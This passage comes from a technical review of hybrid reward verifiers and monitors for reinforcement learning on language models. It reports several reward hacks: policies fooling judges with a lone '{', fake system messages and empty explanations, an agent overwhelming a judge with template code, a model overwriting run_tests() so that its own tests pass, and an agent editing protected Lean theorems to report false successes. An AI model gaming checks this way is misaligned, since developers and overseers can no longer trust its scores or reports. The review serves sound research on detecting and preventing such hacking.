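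Every generative judge accepted some of the false answers. The highest acceptance rate was 77.9%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on empty explanations. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of all the false answers, while the model it was tuned from accepted 12.3%. Acceptance rose for 11 of the 13 types, and rose most for fake system messages, from 1.7% to 32.5%. Acceptance of random characters fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still learned to write them.

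The two judges differed in their prompts as well as their fine-tuning. The untuned judge's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as an example. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the original question but not that instruction. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of fine-tuning.

A larger judge helps only to a degree. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the false answers on average, but a mathematics-specialised version of the same size accepted 12.0%. A newer model can still fail often on one particular string. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings they tried.

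### Discriminative judges

The two most robust judges in the test were versions of xVerify, a discriminative judge. Huang and colleagues found that the 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the false answers and the 3-billion-parameter version, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted 0.4%. Neither version accepted any single type of false answer more than 1.1% of the time.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained these judges on responses from a range of language models to mathematical, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, and people checked the difficult maths problems and any response whose two labels differed. The researchers then added variations, such as equivalent forms of the same expression and different ways of introducing a final answer, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples. On the maths questions in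 their test set, the smallest xVerify judged 94.6% of responses correctly, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify.

Huang and colleagues repeated their training experiment with xVerify-3B-Ia judging the answers that the rule rejected. The training reward never differed from the oracle reward by more than 0.004. At step 550, well after the fine-tuned generative judge had failed, the training reward was 0.556 and the oracle reward was 0.553. The AIME 2024 score was 21.7, the highest of any run on that dataset, but the test is small and the score had moved between 16.2 and 19.3 over the preceding checkpoints.

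Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the lack of text to steer and the simple training labels. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either, because xVerify was also trained on different data from the generative judges, with far more variety in the form of the answers. A cleaner test would train one model on the same examples twice, once to give a verdict directly and once to reason first. The result does support their advice to use a rule alone if it misses little and to add a judge, preferably a discriminative one, if it misses a lot.

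### What static accuracy predicts

The table compares the cascades that Huang and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Precision and recall are averages over the four static test sets. The benchmark scores come from each run's best checkpoint, except xVerify's, which comes from step 550. General-verifier is a generative judge that another team trained to check answers.

| Judge behind the rule | Precision of cascade | Recall of cascade | False answers accepted by judge | Six-benchmark average | AIME 2024 |
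|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 92.9% | – | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 98.0% | 95.7% | 12.3% | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned) | 98.1% | 96.8% | 18.8% | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| General-verifier | 99.1% | 98.8% | 7.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.4% | not reported | 21.7 |

The fine-tuned judge has higher precision and recall than the untuned one, but nobody could have predicted the collapse from these figures, because they describe how a judge treats genuine attempts at an answer. Random guessing had a precision of about 17% on the answers that the rule had rejected, so roughly 170 in every 1,000 were correct. The judges' precision and recall imply that the untuned judge accepted about 83 of those 170 and the fine-tuned one about 105. Each also accepted about 39 of the 830 wrong answers, or 5%. But the fine-tuned judge accepts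 a lone "{" on 63% of problems, whereas Lyu and colleagues measured only 13% for the untuned judge. A model that is trying to solve the problem hardly ever writes "{", so a test set drawn from such models contains almost no examples of it. The fine-tuning data also contained almost none, although other researchers have since trained judges to reject empty answers.

Lyu and colleagues also used the two judges in new training runs, where they planted the nonsense patterns in the policy beforehand and made the judge the only source of reward. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, however, policies exploited it in all three runs, and exploited the untuned judge in one of three. No policy exploited xVerify. Across 24 runs with four judges, the researchers measured how well a judge's static accuracy separated the patterns that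 policies exploited from those they didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.379, so exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. With only four judges, this is a reason to distrust static accuracy as a safety test, but not a reason to think that accuracy itself does harm.

A judge's static accuracy is a rough guide to how much a policy can learn from it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. Above that level, extra accuracy seems to help little. The cascade using General-verifier recognised three percentage points more of the correct answers than the one using the untuned judge, but the model trained with it scored slightly lower. The General-verifier cascade helped most where the rule missed the most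 correct answers. On the science questions, where the rule's recall was only 47%, it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 3.6 points over the rule alone.

xVerify is another example. It is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of responses, but according to Gupta and Joshi, using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. Part of the reason may be that a policy can adapt to a strict rule. They report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box that it looks for. In a static test, every missing box counts against the rule, whereas during training the policy can learn to supply it.

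A run without a collapse is also weak evidence that a judge is safe. General-verifier accepted 28.5% of the empty explanations and 22.1% of the answers that merely claimed authority, yet Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking in any of their runs with it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the weaknesses in the untuned judge. Lyu and colleagues' policy did exploit that judge in one run, which shows that the weaknesses were real.

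## Checks that must be passed before the other score counts

A gate can only reduce reward, unlike the second checker in a cascade, which can only add it. A response that fails the gate loses some or all of the reward that another checker would have given. When both checkers return yes or no, a gate is the "both" connection, which closes more loopholes than "either" but rejects more correct answers. How well a gate works depends on what it tests and how much reward a failure removes.

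### What a failed check costs

The simplest option is to set the reward to zero. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, do this for open-ended tasks, where a language model grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. The reward is the share of criteria that the response meets, multiplied by a score of 0 or 1 for each criterion that targets a known hack:

reward = (share of criteria met) × s₁ × s₂ × …

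One violation therefore cancels the whole reward.

Subtracting points for a failure is weaker than withholding credit because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, a policy can make up for the deduction by adding more material that earns credit. Its rubrics use "failure clauses" instead. If a medical answer delays urgent care, for example, it gets no credit for that part of the rubric, whatever else it contains. The policy can still compensate in other parts, because their scores are added together. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds simulated work tasks for agents, combines program and judge scores in a weighted sum but caps the total if the agent breaks a "red-line" rule.

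Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided veto in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main reward model learned from about 5 million human votes between pairs of images. When they trained an image generator on such a reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, so they added detectors for specific hacks, such as unrequested garbled text. If a detector fires, an above-average preference score drops to the average, and a below-average score stays as it is. The policy gets no reward for passing the detectors. But the veto is fairly mild. A flagged image with a normalised score of +1.5 drops to 0, which still beats an unflagged image at −0.4 on this part of the reward.

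In GRPO, the effect of a failed check also depends on the other responses in the group. The table shows the advantages in two groups of four responses. The first group contains a correct response, a hack that the main verifier accepts but the gate catches, and two ordinary wrong answers. The second contains a hack and three wrong answers.

| Treatment of the hack | Group 1: correct | Group 1: hack | Group 1: each wrong | Group 2: hack | Group 2: each wrong |
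|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward set to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Removed from the group | +1.41 | – | −0.71 | – | 0 |

A reward of zero discourages the hack only if some other response in the group does better. On problems that the policy can't solve, a zero reward stops the hack from spreading but doesn't reverse it. A negative reward pushes the policy away from the hack, but it also makes ordinary wrong answers more likely. Removing the hacked response never discourages the hack directly.

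### Rules that guard a judge

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes format and style checks used alongside content checks. On questions with a reference answer, the policy must put its final answer between two special markers, and the verifier compares only that text with the reference. The GLM-V Team had found that language models often extracted the wrong text from varied or very long responses. The markers also reduce the amount of text that could influence the judge. On questions without a reference answer, a response that uses the markers gets a minimal reward. The style check gives a low reward to responses that mix a lot of Chinese and English or contain large blocks of repeated text.

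These checks catch loops and muddled language, but they would miss the answer from the team's pilot run, "a correct number between 0 and 10", because it is short, in one language, and fits between the markers. It would also pass a rule that looks for a digit, but not one that accepts only a single number.

The same condition applies to any gate. It closes a loophole only if it tests a property that the imitation lacks. The property should also be hard to add. A format rule would reject a bare "{", but a policy could learn to write the "{" between the markers. (A later section describes what happened when researchers blocked single patterns by rule.)

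The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a check aimed at false claims. On instruction-following tasks, programs check requirements that code can measure, such as length, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. A further "hack-check" layer checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Such a claim is what separates an imitation from a good response. To detect it, though, the layer has to determine whether the response followed the instruction, which was also the purpose of the first two checks. The report doesn't specify whether the layer is a program or a model, or how much a false claim reduces the reward.

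For creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers, K2 compares pairs of its own responses. Two of its criteria aim to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. The second criterion would exclude many of the empty explanations that fooled the judges Huang and colleagues tested, and a grader can apply it without knowing the right answer. Breaking either criterion doesn't automatically disqualify a response, since K2 can weigh even mandatory criteria against its other preferences. The limit on length is firmer, because each type of task has a token budget and training cuts off and penalises any response that exceeds it.

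Applying criteria more accurately doesn't catch a fault that the criteria omit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared the responses without the rubric. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material.

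### How an agent fooled the judge in a hybrid

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, had to add a gate to a verifier that was already a hybrid. Gaia2 is a benchmark for agents that use a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference list written by people. A program first confirms that the agent used the right tools the right number of times. The verifier then matches the actions one by one. Fields such as email IDs must be identical, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference. The actions must also follow the required order and timing. The agent succeeds only if every reference action has a match.

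On 450 hand-labelled runs, this verifier had 99% precision and 95% recall. The same language model had 53% precision and 83% recall when it judged whole runs from a single prompt containing all the criteria. Exact checks therefore help a great deal on ordinary attempts.

The researchers also used an initial version of the verifier as the reward in training experiments. In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only action that counts is the final message to the user. An agent passes the tool check by sending one message, so only the judge evaluates the content. During training, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge. In one example, the agent said it would name the contact who appears in most calendar events, but then wrote nested "if" and "else" statements with no name in them,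 and the judge accepted the message.

The hybrid's judge failed on the tasks where the exact checks had almost nothing to test. The 99% precision doesn't measure resistance to such exploits, because it comes from labelled runs by agents trying to solve the benchmark.

Froger and colleagues added a "style" check that was the same for every task. They found that it stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments, though they give no figures. A language model also made this new check, so the fix added a second learned judgement rather than a rule. It probably worked because judging style is easier than judging correctness. A model can recognise that a message full of template code is a strange reply to a user without working out whether the answer is right. But a wrong city in a well-written sentence would pass the style check, and the original judge would still have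 to catch it.

### Stricter checks for an exploitable rule

Rule-based checks can also be fooled. To stop bare lists of trains from passing as rules, Helff and colleagues used a stricter checker that renames every train and car. It leaves attributes such as colour and length unchanged, so a rule about red cars still works.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps each, one with the weak checker and one with the strict checker. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout. In the copy trained with the weak checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak checker's score kept climbing while the strict checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the copy trained with the strict checker.

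The loophole can also stay hidden until a model has trained for long enough. Olmo-3 32B took no shortcuts on the benchmark's 1,000 puzzles. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

Renaming is close to an ideal gate because a genuine rule doesn't mention names, so the stricter check rejects no good answers. But it only catches bad answers that rely on names. A formula that picks out each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths would still pass, even though it is as useless as a list of names for classifying new trains.

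Another kind of check detects tampering. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated agents that write programs with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An agent running on a Kimi model often edited protected parts of the file, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers added a program that checks whether the protected sections are unchanged and whether the agent has added any axioms. This closes the loophole because the program detects changes to the theorem's text even when the proof of the altered theorem is valid Lean. However, this was an evaluation, so no policy was trained against the new check.

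### Penalising or removing hacked solutions

The stricter check in Helff and colleagues' experiment was exact, but developers more often have to rely on a second check that makes its own mistakes. *Steering RL Training* benchmarks ways to use such a check.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not the fact that a solution could replace this function by defining its own version. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. A response counted as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

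Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack on 0.09% of problems. With no intervention, it discovered the loophole in every run, typically within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked 79% of the time on new problems, even though the name of the test function now varied. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of its replacement functions were empty, while others printed results without checking them or tested only the easy examples from the prompt.

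The researchers then tried several monitors, which flag responses as hacks. One used the real tests and was always right. Others were copies of it with some verdicts flipped to make them right 90% or 70% of the time. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal activations. The last was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge.

A flag led to either a penalty or screening. The penalty subtracted 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. Screening removed the response from the update. Each combination had three training runs.

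With the perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Models trained with either method solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain. Some hacking remained with screening because the monitor flagged only complete hacks. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem kept their full reward, and they became more common during training. As the table above shows, a hack whose reward has been cancelled gets a negative advantage when another response in the group does better, whereas a screened hack has no effect.

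Penalties also prevented more hacking than screening when the monitor was imperfect. The probe was right on only about 80% of responses during training, but using it for a penalty held the hacking rate at 0% in all three runs. When it was used for screening, the model learned the hack in one run. The judge's accuracy fell from 67% before training to about 50% during training. A penalty based on the judge still gave protection, while the model learned the hack in two of the three screening runs. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The number of runs was small, and results varied a lot between them.

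The judge could be useful at 50% accuracy because it still caught 85–95% of the hacks. Most of its errors were therefore false alarms, which hurt training. Under both screening and penalties, models trained with the judge learned much less about programming than those trained with the probe or the perfect monitor. At equal accuracy, final coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. A false alarm under screening only wastes an honest response, but under a penalty it also trains the policy to avoid whatever that response did.

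The penalty run that failed used the monitor that was right 90% of the time. When this monitor catches a hack, the response keeps only its 0.5 points for formatting. When it misses one, the response gets 3.5. A hack therefore earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A failed honest attempt scored 0.5, so on problems the model couldn't solve, hacking still scored higher on average. If we ignore false alarms, an honest attempt scored higher on average than a hack only when honest attempts succeeded more than 10% of the time.

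The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average for a hack to −0.1. In general, if the monitor catches a share d of the hacks and passing the tests earns 3 points, the penalty must exceed 3/d to make a hack worth less than a failed attempt. For d = 0.9, that is 3.33. A gate that only cancels the reward can't meet this condition unless it catches every hack. A larger penalty also makes each false alarm more harmful.

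Screening can also fail when the judge flags too many responses. In one run with the judge, the policy's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was right far less than half the time on the longest ones. It began to flag nearly everything, so the few hacks it missed made up almost all of the responses left in the update, and training reinforced them strongly. The growth in length suggests that the policy had learned to evade the judge, but one run isn't enough to establish this.

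The researchers built all of these monitors for a hack they already knew about. The probe was trained on examples written by models that had discovered the loophole, and the judge's prompt listed overwriting the evaluation function as the first hack. The benchmark therefore measures how well a second check suppresses a known hack and doesn't test how well it would find a new one.

### Good answers that a gate rejects

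Each added check is another way for a good response to fail. For example, a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer typically gets a reward of zero, even if its reasoning so far is sound. The GLM-V Team found that this wasted computation and added noise to training on hard problems. They inserted a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer, so that the verifier has something to grade.

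Format gates cause trouble if the policy often fails them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that mixing format and correctness rewards can destabilise training when format errors are frequent. It recommends teaching the format with supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins. The gate then rarely rejects a correct answer just for its format.

A check can also fail to run, for instance when a program crashes or times out. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) separates such failures from valid negative verdicts. If a gate scores both as zero, good responses lose credit because of faults in the grading system. Developers can catch some of these problems in advance by running each new verifier on a reference solution and on deliberate failures, as *Cowork-Gym* does. In the Lean evaluation, if the agent has edited a protected section, the program restores the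 original text and gives the agent up to three retries before it records a failure.

Some checks make sense only for certain prompts. Ban and colleagues penalise unrequested additions to an image, but a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for flowers or a passer-by. A language model therefore sorts the prompts in advance, and the check applies only to those that call for strict adherence. The model agreed with human labels of strictness on 89.5% of 400 prompts, so the check may be wrongly applied or wrongly skipped on roughly one prompt in ten.

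Rejections are most troublesome when they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. K2's rules against self-assessment are meant to keep self-praise out of responses, but they also penalise phrases such as "this may not be accurate". The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that this may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions and lead the model to overstate its certainty. The rules can thus encourage a confident tone, which is a common form of surface imitation.

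## Blending rule results and judge scores into one reward

Most cascades and gates reduce the judge's assessment to yes or no. A blend combines the rule's result with a reward model's score and keeps the detail in that score. Blending is most attractive on hard problems, where the rule often rejects every response in a group and leaves GRPO without a learning signal. But on those problems, only the learned score guides the policy.

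*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), a method that tries to keep the detail in judge scores without letting them override the rule.

### How rules and a reward model grade awkward answers

They first compared several verifiers on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues collected. Three language models answered each question, which gave 750 responses. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted responses that scored above a cut-off. The last column is calculated from the other two.

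| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Rule: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Rule: math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Generative judge: General-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
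| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

(The first and third rules come from verl, a widely used training library.)

The reward model accepts many correct answers that the rules miss, but also many wrong ones. Its false-positive rate here is between 18% and 46%, far above the 2% that El Mansouri and colleagues estimated on easier problems with synthetic wrong answers. At a cut-off of 7, it accepts fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the best rule. It would therefore be a poor replacement for that rule, but it might still help rank responses that the rule treats as equal.

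### Two separate bands

HERO uses the reward model only for such rankings. For each prompt, it splits the responses into those the rule accepted and those it rejected. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

Rejected by the rule: −α + 2αu

Accepted by the rule: 1 − β + 2βu

Rejected responses therefore receive rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. Tao and colleagues call this stratified normalization.

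Here is an example with α and β both at 0.1. The last two columns show the advantages under standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Response | Rule | Reward-model score | u | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | accepts | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| Polished but wrong | rejects | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
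| Ordinary wrong | rejects | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Careless wrong | rejects | 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

The polished answer has three times the correct answer's raw score, so a simple weighted sum could easily have ranked it first. With HERO it stays far behind. (The correct answer gets 0.9 whatever its score, because it is the only one in its set and the formula then gives u = 0.)

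The bands stay apart only if α + β is less than 1. The definition allows each to be as high as 1, but Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems that a rule can check easily and 0.1 for the others, which leaves a wide gap.

The gap preserves the rule's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Suppose the polished answer was correct, but in a form the rule didn't recognise. HERO would still push the policy away from this false negative, only less strongly than the rule alone would. A cascade whose judge recognised the answer would reward it as much as the other correct answer.

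There is one more step. HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, and σ̄ is its running average. The weight ranges from 0.5 to 2 in the paper's default settings. It gives more influence to prompts whose scores vary widely, because Tao and colleagues consider them more informative.

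### What HERO gained

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own correct responses. They then ran GRPO on three sets of 2,000 maths problems. The first set contained problems on which a generated solution had passed the rule-based check, the second contained problems on which it had failed, and the third was an even mix of both. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt.

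| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
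| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Rule | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

The hard-to-verify tests were HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. HERO scored highest in every comparison. It had its biggest lead, 66.3 against 57.1 for the rule and 54.6 for the reward model, after training on problems the rule could check. When the rule rarely accepted anything, HERO's lead on the hard tests shrank to between two and three points. With this model, the method seems to depend on a rule that works most of the time.

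HERO also had the highest averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, but the pattern was different. On the hard tests, it beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.3 points after training on easy-to-verify problems (32.6 against 30.3) and by 3.7 points after training on hard-to-verify ones (34.6 against 30.9).

An ordinary judge also came fairly close to HERO. Tao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to accept or reject answers and used its verdicts as the only reward. Trained on the mixed problems, this policy scored 63.3 on the hard tests, against 64.1 for HERO. They didn't report results for a cascade that used this judge only on answers the rule rejected, which would be the natural comparison.

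An appendix reports a test of simple blending, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the rule's result and the reward model's score. The hard-to-verify column for this test covers only HardVerify-Math.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, rule weighted 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, rule weighted 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
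| Sum, rule weighted 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The paper concludes that simple blending destabilises training, but its scores show a milder effect. The best sum of rule results and reward model scores did about as well as the rule alone, so adding the reward model didn't help the policy or ruin it.

A weight of 0.9 on the rule gave the worst result on the easy tests, possibly because the reward model's scores were on a much larger scale than the rule's. In other runs, the reward model's average score rose above 40. If the researchers blended such scores without rescaling them, the reward model would have dominated the blended reward even at a weight of 0.1. The paper doesn't state whether they rescaled the scores.

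Most of HERO's benefit came from grading the rejected responses, for which the rule offers the least protection. With graded rewards for rejected responses and a fixed reward for accepted ones, the policy scored 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math. Grading only the accepted responses gave 60.3 and 65.2, and grading neither gave 59.4 and 62.2. A reward model ten times larger made little difference.

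### When every response fails the rule

If the rule rejects the whole group, there is no upper band and only the learned score separates the responses. The mean reward is then −α + 2αū, where ū is the average of u, and the standard deviation is 2α times the standard deviation of u. Standard GRPO gives

A_i = (u_i − ū) / standard deviation of u

The α drops out, as the 1% weight on style did in the earlier weighted sum. A narrow band keeps rejected responses below accepted ones, but it doesn't limit the reward model's influence when every response is rejected.

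If a second careless answer replaces the correct one in the earlier example, the reward model's scores become 12, 7, 2 and 2. The polished wrong answer's advantage then rises from −0.32 to +1.51.

Such groups are common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of prompts on which every sampled response got zero reward. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, one pass through the data lowered that share only from 45.6% to 39.9% on the MATH dataset and from 82.9% to 78.2% on the harder DAPO-MATH. The shares for a 7-billion-parameter model were a little lower.

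HERO has this weakness at full strength only if it divides by the standard deviation. The paper mentions GRPO and the verl library but gives no formula for the advantage, so it's unclear whether it does. Without the division, the polished answer's advantage would be 0.125 before the prompt weight, about a fifth of the correct answer's advantage in the mixed group.

The test of the prompt weight offers an indirect clue about whether HERO divides by the standard deviation. The weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so the division would cancel it as well, and HERO with and without the weight would be the same algorithm. The Qwen runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the weight couldn't have acted through that. Yet the weighted version scored 62.0 against 60.8 on the easy tests and 73.2 against 69.4 on HardVerify-Math.

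Either HERO doesn't divide, or these differences are due to chance. Chance is plausible, since 3.8 points on 250 questions is about ten questions. The paper's learning curves also start 3.6 points apart on a maths benchmark, although both runs began from the same model. HERO's nine-point lead over the rule is harder to explain by chance, but the smaller differences between its variants deserve little weight.

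Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model scores an accepted response above a rejected one from the same group. The median was 92% and the mean 79%, and in about one group in seven the ranking was close to chance. Because the measurement requires at least one accepted response, it doesn't show whether the model ranks responses sensibly in groups where all of them were rejected, which are the groups where the ranking depends on the reward model alone.

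The reward model can fail on hard-to-verify problems. When it was the only reward, the average score it gave on these problems rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to nearly zero by step 150. Training with the same reward model stayed stable on easy-to-verify problems.

HERO's published learning curves cover only the easy-to-verify problems. The results table doesn't show whether HERO prevents the collapse on the hard-to-verify ones, because training with the reward model alone also scores a respectable 55.1 on them, presumably from a checkpoint before its collapse.

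### Other ways to set the scale

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a hybrid reward whose advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Instead, the method subtracts the group mean from each reward and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6. The paper gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although quality varies far more in the first. In a comparison with everything else unchanged, dropping the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. The higher reward is weak evidence that the change helped, because a policy could also raise its reward by exploiting the judge.

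*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains image generators on two rewards, a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the image matches the prompt and a learned preference score. The two have very different spreads, so the one that varies more would dominate a simple sum. The researchers therefore normalise each reward within the group before adding them. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on the combination improved both.

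That solves the scale problem in mixed groups, but not the problem in groups where every image fails. If every image gets the same checklist score, the checklist has no effect, while the preference score still counts at full strength.

*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) uses a process reward model, a learned judge that scores each step of a solution. It centres these scores differently depending on whether the final answer was correct. This can stop wrong solutions from earning a high average score for good-looking steps. But if every solution in a group is wrong, subtracting a constant from their scores changes nothing, because GRPO already subtracts the group average.

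### Using the learned score only in failed groups

Agrawal and colleagues went further and let a process reward model control training, but only on groups where every response fails the rule. If some responses pass and others fail, training uses the rule alone. If all pass, there is no update. This is nearly the reverse of what the analysis of HERO might suggest, because it uses the learned score only where no rule can correct it.

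The experiments used a rule-based maths checker and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. Each row of the table is for a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Product" means the researchers multiplied the scores of all the steps to get one reward for the response.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product alone | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
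| Rule, with product in failed groups | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's step-level rewards alone | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate (rule, with step-level rewards in failed groups) | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Using the product alone as the reward failed badly. The policy learned to write long solutions that scored well but ended in wrong answers. These solutions followed a tidy sequence of steps and used certain stock words. In one, the policy worked through a problem about nested circles and squares in neatly labelled stages but made a basic error on the way.

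Applying the same score only to failed groups was enough to prevent this. The third row uses the crude product, so the protection comes from the restriction, not from VeriGate's more elaborate treatment of steps. But the benefit over the rule alone was modest and mostly confined to AMC, a small competition test.

This is probably because the rule still grades the other prompts. If the policy starts to write polished nonsense everywhere, its nonsense on those prompts gets a negative advantage whenever another response in the group is correct. Similarly, in the alternation experiment by Egashira and colleagues, using the correct checker on every second step prevented a collapse. HERO's results with Qwen3-4B also fit this explanation, since they were best when the rule could grade most of the training problems, but its results with OctoThinker-8B do not.

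The collapse didn't occur in a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.0 on GSM8K with the product alone and 92.3 with the rule. The larger model may have been less prone to the hack. But the researchers also trained it differently, updating only a small set of added parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

To compute its own step-level reward, VeriGate adds up the process scores from each step to the end of the solution, so a step gets credit for what it leads to. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a scoring bias has no effect on training if it shifts or scales all the sums in a group equally.

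That guarantee is limited, because a policy normally tries a new trick in some responses before using it in all of them, and at that stage the trick does change the ranking. Adding up step scores could also favour longer solutions. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a ten-step solution gets a sum of 5, while the first step of a five-step solution gets 2.5.

The researchers also trained on a set of only previously failed prompts, which removes most of the rule's influence. With the product as the reward, the process score rose quickly while the rule's reward stayed flat. To check whether the solutions had improved, they scored outputs with Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model not used in training. The product-trained policy averaged 0.51 on the model it was trained against and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies earned less than 0.02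 from the rule, so although VeriGate's solutions may have been better reasoned, hardly any were correct.

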